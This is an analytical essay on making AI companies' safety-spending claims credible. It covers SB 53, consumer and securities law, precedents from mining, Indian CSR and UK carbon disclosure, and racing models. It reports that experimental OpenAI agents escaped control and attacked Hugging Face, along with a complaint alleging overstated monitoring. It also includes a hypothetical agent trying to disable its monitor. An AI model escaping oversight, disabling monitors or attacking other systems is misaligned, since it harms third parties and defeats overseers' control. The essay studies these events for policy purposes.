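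In the inequality, G was positive and R was close to zero. The disappearances also resemble what happened to OpenAI's compute pledge, on which the company has never published a progress figure.

In *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions, and reputation risk*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) used a language model to measure how many of the climate commitments lacked specifics in each of 14,584 annual reports that large companies published between 2010 and 2020. Companies that supported voluntary disclosure initiatives tended to be vaguer, while companies that investors had singled out for pressure tended to be more specific. Vaguer companies also tended to have faster-growing emissions. These are correlations, so they don't show that joining an initiative makes a company vague.

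The comparison with AI is limited because there are only a handful of frontier developers, and journalists watch them far more closely than they watch a typical company with a carbon target. The press reported the Superalignment team's collapse within days, but that was because its leaders resigned. A safety team that quietly received half its promised chips for three months would attract about as little attention as a missed emissions target.

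### SB 53's rule on false statements

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's archive of AI laws, bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Only the Attorney General can sue for a fine, and only large developers are liable for one, so the law sets no fine for a smaller frontier developer that breaks the rule.

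The rule could cover a false claim about how much of a company's compute goes to safety. If a company says that 10% of its compute goes to research on keeping AI under control when the true figure is 4%, it has made a false statement about how it manages a catastrophic risk. But the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one of a few listed ways, so the rule probably wouldn't cover a company that exaggerated its work on bias or ordinary reliability.

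Because the rule also covers misleading statements, it can apply to figures like the 11.8% above. But it exempts any statement that the company made in good faith and that was "reasonable under the circumstances". There are no agreed rules on what counts as safety spending, so a company could defend a wide range of figures as reasonable. The exemption was another of the amendments that the California State Assembly lists.

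*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in early 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Altman had said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's safety framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before release.

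OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were needed only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

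California's Department of Justice told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no penalty is known to have followed. Whoever was right, the dispute shows the advantage a company has when it writes its own promises. If the wording is loose, the company can later choose the reading it prefers, much as OpenAI did with its 20% pledge.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because the law asks for so little.

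### Consumer-protection law

State attorneys general can also use older laws against deceptive business practices. The largest case so far concerns something close to safety effort. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, for about two and a half days. State attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 4 August, saying it might have broken consumer-protection law and asking it to preserve its records. California served a subpoena at the end of September and sued on 16 November.

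California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly made misleading assurances to the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. According to the complaint, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, and failed to follow its own internal policies. The complaint also says that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

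*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared "to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company took the problem seriously and had worked constructively with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the claims. The complaint's title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its nuisance law rather than SB 53, although a claim under the Unfair Competition Law can rest on a breach of another statute.

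If Bonta is right, OpenAI overstated how carefully it monitored its own experiments, and such monitoring is a large part of what safety compute is used for. Nobody outside OpenAI could see the monitoring, so the question reached a court only after another company had been hacked. Bonta complains that even then OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

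Small fines for each violation of consumer law can add up to far more than SB 53's fines. California's Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. If a court counted just 100,000 of ChatGPT's millions of Florida users as separate violations, the maximum would be $1 billion. With a 10% chance of paying that, the expected penalty would be $100 million, a thousand times the expected penalty under SB 53. Courts have a lot of discretion over how to count violations, so the real number could be much lower.

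Florida is also suing Altman personally. If only the company is fined, its shareholders bear the loss, and the executive who approved the claim may lose nothing.

Consumer law works best against statements that customers might rely on when they choose a product. A false figure in a research blog or a letter to the Senate is harder to challenge this way. Courts also tend to excuse vague boasts because they assume no sensible person relies on them. The Florida complaint quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", but that statement is much easier to defend in court than a percentage. Liability therefore gives companies a reason to stay vague, which undermines the purpose of disclosure.

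### Securities law

Investors have stronger protection against false claims. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its first cases over exaggerated claims about AI. SEC (2024) found that Delphia, an investment adviser, had claimed from 2019 to 2023 that it used clients' data and machine learning to pick investments, when it had no such ability. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

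In January 2025 the SEC acted against Presto Automation, a listed company that had said its AI system removed the need for people to take orders at drive-through restaurants, when in fact people had to step in for the vast majority of orders. Presto paid no fine. Three months later the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, alleging that he had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases that contract workers were completing by hand. Nate was a private company, so this kind of law can apply to unlisted developers too.

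None of these cases concerned safety, but a company that claims safety work it hasn't done is making the same sort of statement as one that claims to have built AI that it hasn't. An investigator could check either claim against internal records.

Going public adds a further risk, because people who buy shares in the offering can sue over a material false statement in the registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Unlike SB 53's fine, damages grow with investors' losses. If the truth about a safety budget lowered the value of a trillion-dollar company by 0.1%, shareholders as a group would lose $1 billion, and those who had bought at the inflated price could try to recover their part of that loss.

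However, the false statement has to matter to a reasonable investor. If investors regard safety spending as waste, a company could argue that overstating it misled nobody about the value of its shares.

Securities law also gives companies more reason to be frank about risks than about their safety effort. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that Anthropic's registration statement contains more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including a warning of "existential risks to humanity". Such warnings help protect a company against later claims by shareholders that they weren't told of the risks. A precise figure for safety spending offers no similar protection and is another statement that shareholders can challenge.

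### Employees who know the truth

All these laws depend on somebody discovering the overstatement, and employees are best placed to do so. If 25 people know that a company's safety figure is false, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 40% (1 − 0.98²⁵). If only five people know, the chance is about 10%. A company can therefore reduce its risk of exposure by limiting how many people see both the claim and the records behind it.

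SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe it has broken the act, including the rule on false statements. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

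The engineer who schedules jobs on the cluster may know better than anyone how compute is really divided, but may not be responsible for safety risks. An engineer who isn't would fall outside SB 53's new whistleblower protections and have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. Amendments to the bill removed contractors from the new protections. The new protections also don't cover reporting to a journalist, which is how the public learned about the refused requests at OpenAI.

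Employees' reports to the state under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law. The Attorney General will publish a yearly summary of them from January 2027, but it must be anonymised. An employee's report might lead to a lawsuit, but it won't by itself correct what investors believe.

Securities law offers whistleblowers money as well as protection. The SEC pays them 10% to 30% of what it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million. SB 53 offers no reward. An employee who reports a company risks a career and valuable shares, so whether the company is publicly listed may affect the decision to report more than SB 53 does.

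### Acts that are hard to fake

A company can also make its claims believable without a court, by doing something that a careless company wouldn't copy.

Suppose delaying a model for extra testing costs any company $80 million in lost sales. A careful company expects the tests to save it $50 million by preventing accidents, so its net cost is $30 million. A careless company sees no value in the tests, so its net cost is the full $80 million. If a reputation for safety is worth $60 million, only the careful company delays, and outsiders can tell the two apart. But if the reputation becomes worth $100 million, both companies delay, and outsiders can no longer tell which one is careful. The more customers and investors reward safety, the more a careful company has to give up to prove that it is careful.

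In October 2026, Dario Amodei replied to criticism from Calvin by listing things Anthropic had done for safety at a commercial cost. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the list, which includes supporting SB 53, filtering biological questions very aggressively, delaying Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China and giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Calvin's counterexamples included that Anthropic had signed compute deals worth $500 billion, dropped a commitment to slow down unilaterally if it couldn't show that its models were safe enough, and drafted a bill that would override parts of state law.

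Mowshowitz accepts that the acts on Amodei's list were costly, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to act in several cases. Amodei concedes that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each. For example, delaying Mythos may have reduced sales but also been excellent publicity. Refusing Chinese customers is stronger evidence, because the company gives up revenue for as long as the policy lasts. Even so, such acts show only that a company is willing to make sacrifices, not whether its safety team got 3% or 6% of the chips last quarter.

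When the claim is a number, the best substitute for a court is an outsider who can inspect the records, because inspection raises p, the chance that the company pays a penalty for a false claim. In the earlier example, a false claim was worth $25 million, so with a 10% chance of paying, the penalty had to be $250 million to deter the company. If an auditor would catch the false claim nine times out of ten, about $28 million would be enough. A company that wanted people to believe its figure could set that penalty itself by signing a contract to pay the sum to a charity if the auditor found the figure materially false. No frontier developer is known to have done so.

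### Sincerity and understatement

Not every company exaggerates. Anthropic left misuse filters and dual-purpose work out of its 6%, which made the figure smaller than it could have been. A company may also play down its safety work to investors who think it wasteful, as Mowshowitz suspected Anthropic of doing when he read its registration statement. The same company could overstate its effort to recruits and understate it to shareholders. Publishing one figure that both groups can read makes this harder.

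Thompson thinks Anthropic sincerely believes in its own commitment to safety, and that this belief gives it licence to pursue its business aggressively and even to fight the American government. If he is right, the company could still overstate its safety effort, because people who are convinced that their company is the responsible one will tend to honestly classify doubtful work as safety. SB 53's good-faith exemption would probably protect them, so an outside check on the figure is just as necessary when the company is sincere.

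## Have disclosure rules changed companies' behaviour in other fields?

An outside check can make a company's safety spending figure believable, but publishing the figure may not change how much the company spends. So far, the evidence on whether such reporting changes behaviour comes from other industries, and the most useful evidence concerns mine safety, charitable spending and carbon emissions.

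### Mines: old data in a new place

The Dodd-Frank Act, which the US Congress passed in 2010 mainly to reform finance, also covers mines. The SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011) requires any company that files reports with the SEC and runs a mine, directly or through a subsidiary, to include its safety violations, citations, related legal actions and deaths in those reports. The company must also file a separate notice when it receives certain serious orders, such as one for "imminent danger". The law firm Cooley notes that a company can't leave out a citation just because the authorities later dismissed or reduced it, though it may add an explanation.

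Mine operators already reported all of this information to the Mine Safety and Health Administration, which published it online. The rule only put the data where investors were more likely to see it, so its effects can't come from the release of new facts.

*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners file with the SEC, and so fall under the disclosure rule, with mines whose owners don't. This comparison should cancel out anything that affected all mines, such as better equipment. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, citations fell by about 11%, injuries by 13% and productivity by 0.9% at the mines under the rule, relative to the others. Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, adds that the study covered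 151 SEC-registered owners and counted citations per hour of inspection, so the fall in citations doesn't simply reflect fewer inspections.

In a mine with 1,000 workers and 40 injuries a year, these averages would mean about five fewer injuries a year and the loss of nine workers' output. Most people would think that worthwhile, though the owners pay for it and the miners get most of the benefit.

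The comparison may overstate the effect of disclosure in financial reports. Congress acted a few months after an explosion killed 29 people at a West Virginia mine owned by a large listed company. Inspectors, journalists and unions may then have paid more attention to large listed owners in particular, which could explain some of the improvement. Companies under the rule were also more likely than others to close dangerous mines, which makes their record look better without making any working mine safer.

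The simplest explanation for the improvement is that investors reacted. Chicago Booth reports that when a company disclosed an imminent danger order in an SEC filing, mutual funds' ownership of the company fell more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the government website. The median share-price reaction was also 1.4 percentage points worse, a difference of $140 million for a company worth $10 billion.

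But *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures* found that the market did not react to the safety incidents that coal companies disclosed in their periodic reports, and found only mixed evidence that it reacted to deaths. Both findings could be right, since a table in a quarterly report is easier to overlook than an urgent notice about one dangerous mine. A safety share would be more like the table. Managers might still improve it because they expected somebody to look, but the mining evidence that investors react comes mostly from the urgent notices.

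Where a company publishes a figure seems to matter. Anthropic published its 6% figure alongside measures of how fast AI is developing, where people who follow AI would find it but most fund managers would not. Putting the same number in a quarterly filing might do some good even if close observers already knew it.

The mining data have two advantages over a safety share. Government inspectors write the citations, so a company can't improve its record by reclassifying them. Injuries are also common enough that a reader can compare one year with the next, whereas the catastrophes that AI safety work is meant to prevent may happen once or never. Investors would therefore learn from a published safety share how much effort a company had made, but not whether it had worked.

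Woody objects that the rule exempts mining companies that don't file with the SEC. A similar rule for AI would exempt any developer that stayed private.

### India's two per cent

The closest precedent for a fixed safety share is Section 135 of India's Companies Act 2013, which requires companies above a certain size either to spend at least 2% of their average profit over the past three years on social causes or to explain why they didn't. According to Dharmapala and Khanna's *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (2016), the rule initially covered companies whose net profit exceeded 50 million rupees (about $770,000), or whose sales or net worth passed much higher thresholds. These companies had to set up a board committee to recommend and monitor the spending.

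The penalties were tiny. A company that neither spent the money nor explained itself owed 10,000 rupees for the first day and 1,000 for each further day, which adds up to less than $6,000 over a year. (India has since tightened the rule, and companies must now transfer unspent money to special accounts or public funds.)

To see what investors thought, Dharmapala and Khanna compared companies with profits just above 50 million rupees with companies just below. The two groups should be much alike, except that the rule covers only the first. On 6 August 2010, when the government announced the requirement, companies just above the line lost about 2.6% to 3.3% of their value relative to those just below. If investors expected a company to give away 2% of its profits every year and get nothing back, its value should fall by about 2%. The larger fall suggests that they expected almost no return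 for shareholders and some administrative costs.

*Does Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Create Shareholder Value?* (Manchiraju and Rajgopal, 2017) put the fall at 4.1%. *Who Benefits from Mandatory CSR?* also found that the rule reduced value overall, but profitable companies and makers of everyday consumer goods benefited if they had already been giving voluntarily. In Dharmapala and Khanna's data, the loss was concentrated among companies that advertised little. CSR spending seems to have some value to shareholders when customers notice it.

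Investors might view safety spending more favourably, because some of it protects the company from accidents and lawsuits. Still, the Indian evidence suggests that investors may see a safety budget as a cost and want it cut, whereas investors who dislike a mine's safety record want less harm.

The number of companies that reported giving rose substantially, but some of the increase may come from companies that began to report what they had been giving all along. Most companies hadn't been obliged to disclose their giving before the 2015 financial year, and Dharmapala and Khanna counted missing figures as zero.

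The evidence is better for the 100 largest companies, because India's securities regulator had required them to disclose their spending in the year before the law took effect. Those that had been spending less than 2% increased their spending, and those that had been spending more cut theirs towards 2%. Total spending rose overall. Dharmapala and Khanna concluded that the cuts didn't seem to be explained by companies returning to normal after an unusually generous year.

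There is now some evidence for the worry that a minimum can become a maximum, though it comes from only 100 companies in a different field. One likely reason is that a mandate makes generosity less impressive. Columbia Business School's *What Happens When CSR Is Mandated?* quotes a senior executive at a large Indian conglomerate who said that giving used to build the company's reputation and "now it's just about legal compliance". A company that gave 4% before the law stood out as generous, but afterwards many people would see the first two percentage points as only what the law required.

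India's total rose because companies below the legal minimum increased their spending by more than companies above it cut theirs. With only a few AI developers, a single company could reverse that result. Suppose three companies each have 100 units of compute and use 1%, 3% and 4% of it for safety, while a fourth has 300 units and uses 10%. Their combined total is 38 units. A law then sets a 5% minimum. If the three smaller companies rise to 5% and the large one falls to 7.5%, the total drops to 37.5 units. If the large one also falls to 5%, the total drops to 30.

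The Indian rule also had trouble with definitions. Its list of qualifying causes runs from health and education to the arts and technology incubators, but it excludes spending in the normal course of business. An AI rule would face the same difficulty with ordinary security, which companies would pay for anyway. After the law took effect, the share of covered companies that advertised appears to have fallen, which Dharmapala and Khanna see as consistent with companies swapping one way of improving their image for another. An AI company could likewise fund its safety minimum by cutting related work that the rule didn't count, such as making its models reliable for customers.

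Basing the obligation on profit, as India does, would work badly if applied to AI companies. A developer that lost money for three years would owe nothing, even if it were training a highly dangerous model. Setting the obligation as a share of compute avoids this, because no company can train a model without compute.

### Carbon reports in the United Kingdom

A law in force in the United Kingdom since 2013 requires listed companies incorporated there to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports, but not to reduce them. Companies must report direct emissions, such as those from their own furnaces, and emissions from the energy they buy, but not those of their other suppliers.

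Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, tested whether companies cut their direct emissions under a UK carbon disclosure rule. They used data from the European Union's emissions trading system, which records emissions at each large factory and requires accredited outsiders to verify the figures. After tracing each site to its owner, they compared 24 companies under the UK rule with 104 listed companies elsewhere in the EU from 2009 to 2018. They left out power producers because the UK began charging them an extra carbon price in the year the disclosure rule took effect.

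The companies under the rule cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others. Their gross margins (the share of sales left after production costs) did not change significantly. As with the mines, the site-by-site figures were already public, and the rule only saved readers from having to add them up. More than two-thirds of the affected companies had also been taking part in a voluntary reporting scheme.

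The size of the effect depends on the data and the sample. An earlier draft under the same title, Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2020), put the cut in emissions at 14% to 18%. Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, found about 16%, using figures that companies had volunteered and estimates from data firms. These larger numbers don't prove that companies overstate their own cuts, because the samples also differ. The published 8% is more persuasive because outsiders had verified emissions in the same way before and after the rule. Downar and colleagues can't rule out that other reporting duties in the same law, including environmental ones, contributed to the cut.

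In *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains*, Deng, Hung and Wang (2024) compared 321 companies under the UK rule with 522 others and confirmed that reported emissions fell. But the affected companies' estimated supply-chain emissions, which the rule didn't cover, rose by 4.3%, and total emissions hardly changed. Some companies seem to have moved polluting work to foreign suppliers.

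Estimates of supply-chain emissions are unreliable, so Deng and colleagues also looked at suppliers' direct emissions. These rose at the affected companies' foreign suppliers and fell at their British ones, which had to report under the same law. This strongly suggests that companies were shifting emissions to places where nobody had to report them. However, Deng and colleagues note that Jouvenot and Krueger found no change in supply-chain emissions, so the question isn't settled.

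An AI company could do something similar. Suppose it uses 100 units of research compute, 6 of them for safety. If it pays another company to do 40 units of its capabilities research, its own total falls to 60 and its safety share rises from 6% to 10%, even though the research itself hasn't changed. To prevent this, a reporting rule would have to count research that a company pays others to do.

One encouraging thing about carbon disclosure is that it seems to have had some effect even though the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide is spread over the whole world, as the harm from an AI catastrophe would be. Miners and their families, by contrast, have an obvious reason to press for safer mines. Downar and colleagues suggest that customers, employees and investors may put pressure on a company whose emissions look bad. They also cite research that found a reduction in emissions under an American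 rule for large factories. One possible reason is that managers could compare their plants with other companies' for the first time. AI companies keep their safety spending secret from one another as well as from investors, and a board that learned its company was spending half as much as its rivals might want to know why.

However, an outsider can check a company's reported carbon dioxide emissions against fuel bills and agreed conversion factors. Downar and colleagues describe greenhouse gases as an exception among social and environmental measures, most of which lack a common framework. Safety spending is much more like those other measures than like greenhouse gas emissions.

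They also found that companies with many sites, industries and foreign operations cut their emissions less. Disclosing a figure for the whole group may similarly have less effect on a safety laboratory inside a conglomerate such as Alphabet.

### Letting companies choose the measure

In August 2020 the SEC tried a looser approach. It required listed companies to state their headcount and describe any staffing measures that they use to run the business and that matter to investors. It didn't set standard measures, on the grounds that a supermarket and a software company need to know different things about their staff. Two of the five commissioners voted against the wider package that contained the rule, partly because it lacked specific requirements.

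This freedom makes it hard to compare companies. If a company with 1,000 employees lays off 90 people in a year and another 60 resign, it can report staff turnover of 15% or voluntary turnover of 6%. It can also leave out turnover and publish hours of training or staff survey results instead. A rival with the same losses might choose a different figure, and a reader who compared 15% with 6% would conclude that one company was a much worse place to work. A company can also change measures when the old one starts to look bad, provided it really has changed what it focuses on. The only number every company must give is total headcount, which doesn't show what those people do.

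Of the four cases, workforce disclosure is the closest in subject to AI safety spending, which includes spending on staff, but it offers the least evidence about behaviour. Companies report different things in their filings, so researchers can't simply compare the filings to find out whether companies treated their workers better after 2020. The new accounting rule on pay costs will at least give readers a defined figure.

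If an AI rule asked companies to describe "safety resources that matter to investors", one might report its safety headcount, another the safety share of its research compute, and a third the number of tests it ran before its latest release. Even if all three figures were accurate, nobody could rank the companies because each had reported a different measure.

A period of freedom has some value while people are still working out which measures are useful, but the UK carbon rule shows that a law can fix the important number and leave companies some choice elsewhere. Every company has to report its total emissions in tonnes and also divide them by a measure of its activity that it chooses, such as sales. An AI rule could similarly fix the definition of safety compute and let companies add whatever ratios they think are fair.

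### A test with five companies

If a law made AI companies publish their safety shares, researchers would struggle to tell whether it had worked, because it would affect so few companies. Downar and colleagues estimated a cut of 8%, with a standard error (a measure of how far chance could have moved the estimate) of about 2.5 percentage points. That precision came from 24 affected companies and a large comparison group. With five affected companies that varied just as much, the standard error would be a little over 5 points. The plausible range would then run from a cut of about 18% to a rise of about 3%, so researchers couldn't be confident that the rule had any effect.

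Finding a comparison group would be just as hard. The mining study could use owners that didn't file with the SEC, and the carbon study could use companies in France and Germany. If a law covered every frontier developer, there would be no similar companies left to compare them with.

The effect on AI companies could be much larger than 8%, though, and so easier to see. The mining and carbon rules made facts that were already public more prominent, whereas safety spending is almost entirely hidden. If a company's safety share doubled in the year after a law took effect, readers would notice without statistics, although they might still argue about whether the law or a recent accident caused it.

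But they would need to know what the share was before the law. Researchers in India could see the largest companies cutting back towards 2% only because the securities regulator had asked for the figures a year early. For AI companies, the only known starting point is Anthropic's figure for one week in July 2026.

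## Could making safety spending visible do harm?

If a disclosure law doubled the share of compute that AI companies report using for safety, people would not necessarily be safer. Companies might use the extra compute for work that looks good in a report and neglect work that doesn't appear there. They might also read one another's figures and race harder. Even honest, useful spending could fall far short of what the public needs, because companies would still choose the amount that suits their owners.

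### Spending for show

The economic case for disclosure is that managers with short-term goals invest too little when investors can't see the level of investment. Bebchuk and Stole (1993) reach the same conclusion in *Do Short-Term Objectives Lead to Under- or Overinvestment in Long-Term Projects?* But they also find that these managers invest too much when investors can see the amount and not how productive it is.

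Suppose two AI companies each have a safety team. One team learns a lot from the chips it uses, so its company has good reason to give it many. The other team is mediocre and would learn little from more. Investors can't judge the research, but they can see what share of its chips each company gives to safety, and they reasonably take a high share as a sign of a team that uses its chips well. The company with the mediocre team now gains by raising its share, and the company with the better team has to raise its own even further to distinguish itself.

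Jiang (2025), in *Real effects of accounting disclosures*, a set of lecture slides, works through a simple case. A company is worth r + K, where K is its investment and r is its quality, which only the manager knows. Investing costs K²/(2r), so good companies invest more cheaply. If investors knew r, the manager would choose K = r. When they see only K, they have to work out r from it. Say they expect every company to invest b times its quality. They then estimate r as K/b, and the manager maximises

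K/b + K − K²/(2r)

by choosing K = r(1 + 1/b). Investors' expectation is correct only if b = 1 + 1/b, so b is about 1.62. Every company invests 62% more than is best for its owners, and nobody is fooled about anyone's quality.

In the slides' opposite case, investors get an imprecise report of K and attribute any surprise to measurement error. Extra investment then doesn't raise the share price, so the manager invests nothing, although investing 1 would be best. In a company with r = 1, the owners lose 0.5 if the manager invests nothing and about 0.19 if the manager invests 1.62. Owners may therefore lose less from disclosure than from secrecy, even if disclosure leads to overspending.

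The model's assumption that productivity is hidden fits safety research well. Anyone with the logs can count chip-hours, but it may take years to learn whether an experiment on deception taught researchers anything. The model's assumption that investors reward good safety work is more doubtful. If investors see safety work as waste, no company will overspend on it to impress them. Companies are more likely to overspend to impress recruits, customers and regulators.

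The public also has less reason than the owners to mind overspending. In Jiang's example, the extra investment still produces something, but less than it costs the company. That investment may be well worth making if it also protects people outside the company, but compute is wasted if nobody learns anything from it.

Some economists conclude that accounts should measure investment a little imprecisely. Jiang explains the argument with a model by Chandra Kanodia and colleagues. With suitable numbers, a company that should invest 2 invests only 1 if investors know its quality but can't measure its investment. It invests 3 if they can measure its investment exactly but don't know its quality. If investors are uncertain about both, they respond less strongly to the reported figure than if it were exact, and investment can end up closer to 2.

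Liang (2019), in *How Much Value Does Accounting Imprecision Enhance?*, fitted this model to company data. Imprecise accounts had reduced overinvestment by an estimated 28.6% in capital spending and 4.9% in research and development, and making the research figures another 20% less precise would have brought investment to the best level. These estimates show how much imprecision matters if the theory is right. They also cover spending that companies already report, whereas safety spending is almost entirely secret. An audit based on 240 computing jobs would still leave plenty of imprecision, because its margin of error is 3 percentage points.

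*Should Intangibles Be Measured* comes closest to the question of whether safety spending should have a separate line in company accounts. It finds that separating intangible investments from operating expenses is "not unambiguously desirable", because it changes how investors read the accounts and therefore how much companies invest. By contrast, Chicago Booth's *The Observer Effect in Accounting* describes work by Kanodia and Haresh Sapra in which companies are likely to invest better when accounts measure investment more accurately. Both results depend on what else investors know, which is a reason to publish some evidence of quality along with the amount spent.

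### Work that the figure misses

A teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores has a reason to spend less time on whatever the test leaves out. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) study jobs that combine tasks that are easy to measure with tasks that are harder to measure. Their model can explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when it has good measures of output and its workers respond strongly to incentives, because a strong reward for the measured task would draw effort away from the others.

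Suppose an AI agent tries once during testing to switch off the program that monitors it. A researcher could spend a month reading transcripts, talk to the engineers who built the monitor, and then argue that the launch should wait. This might be the most valuable safety work the company does all year, and it uses almost no compute. Alternatively, the company could rerun its standard deception test on ten times as many prompts, which takes ten times the compute and cuts the test's margin of error to about a third. If the company publishes the share of its compute that goes to safety, only the rerun would noticeably raise that figure.

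How much this matters depends on how hard the company chases the figure. Say a safety team has 100 working days to divide between a days of measured work and b days of unmeasured work, and the benefit is

√a + √b

The best split is 50 days each for measured and unmeasured work, which gives a benefit of 14.1. If publication makes the company value measured work twice as highly as unmeasured work, measured work gets 80 days and the benefit falls by 5%, to 13.4. A team 11% larger would make up the loss. If the company values measured work five times as highly, measured work gets 96 days, the benefit falls by 17%, and the team would have to be 44% larger to make up the loss. Publication can therefore still do some good, provided it also brings in more staff and chips.

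Edmans, Heinle and Huang (2016) apply similar reasoning to what companies tell investors in *The Real Costs of Financial Efficiency When Some Information Is Soft*. They distinguish hard information that a company can prove, such as earnings, from soft information that it can't, such as customer loyalty. In their model, a good company can make an investment that raises its long-run value but also raises the chance of poor earnings this year, which would make it look like a bad company. The more precisely the company reports earnings, the more investors know, but the less the manager wants to invest.

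If the company could prove its long-run value, full disclosure would be best. If it can't, the manager invests the right amount only when the company also withholds its earnings, so partial disclosure can be worse than none. Edmans and colleagues mention companies that seem to have reasoned this way. Google announced when it went public that it wouldn't give earnings guidance, and Porsche lost its place in a German share index in 2001 because it refused to report every quarter.

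Investors in a listed AI developer already see its revenue and earnings, so its hidden safety work is at the disadvantage that Edmans and colleagues describe. Publishing a safety share would make part of that work visible too, so the manager would be less tempted to cut that part. But the month of reading transcripts would stay invisible, and the manager would now have two published figures to improve by taking effort away from it.

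Edmans and colleagues even see a case for legal limits on disclosure. Managers with good earnings report them precisely, so investors assume that a vague company has something to hide, and companies that would prefer to stay vague can't. Disclosure of safety shares hasn't followed this pattern so far, and AI companies are a long way from disclosing too much. No rival is known to have published its own figure in response to Anthropic's, perhaps because investors discount a number that nobody has checked or don't care about it.

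### Do rivals race harder when they know more?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) finds that the danger can increase when AI developers know more about each other's capabilities. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, set by luck, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can improve its chances by cutting safety. The winner causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

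The race also depends on enmity, e, and the highest capability a team can have, μ. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability matters more than cutting corners.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, a leader who is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. When teams don't know even their own capabilities, none of them knows that a rival is close behind, and all choose the same safety level. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

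| Conditions | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The lower row shows an exception noted by Armstrong and colleagues. When enmity and μ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. It is still safest for no team to know any team's capabilities, including its own, but AI companies can't return to that state because they test their own models and can buy access to their rivals'.

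A later paper, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), also makes the result less clear-cut. It finds that revealing capabilities lowers risk when rivals learn that they are far apart, because they then compete less, but raises it when they learn that they are close, because they compete harder.

All of this concerns capabilities, and rivals can infer little about a company's capabilities from the share it spends on safety. The more relevant question is how a company reacts when it learns how careful its rivals are.

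Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, note that the teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so none can watch a rival and respond. In their own model, two companies keep developing a technology until each decides to stop for good, and further development may cause a disaster that ends both companies' profits. When the danger is high enough, each would like to stop if the other does. Both stop if each would learn quickly enough that the other had stopped, but if that news is slow to arrive, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain.

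However, more transparency doesn't always help. When companies have only moderate trust in each other, getting news of each other's actions faster means that each loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. A small improvement in transparency can therefore ruin an arrangement in which both would have stopped at once, and it takes a larger improvement to restore that arrangement. If trust is low enough, they race to disaster however transparent they are.

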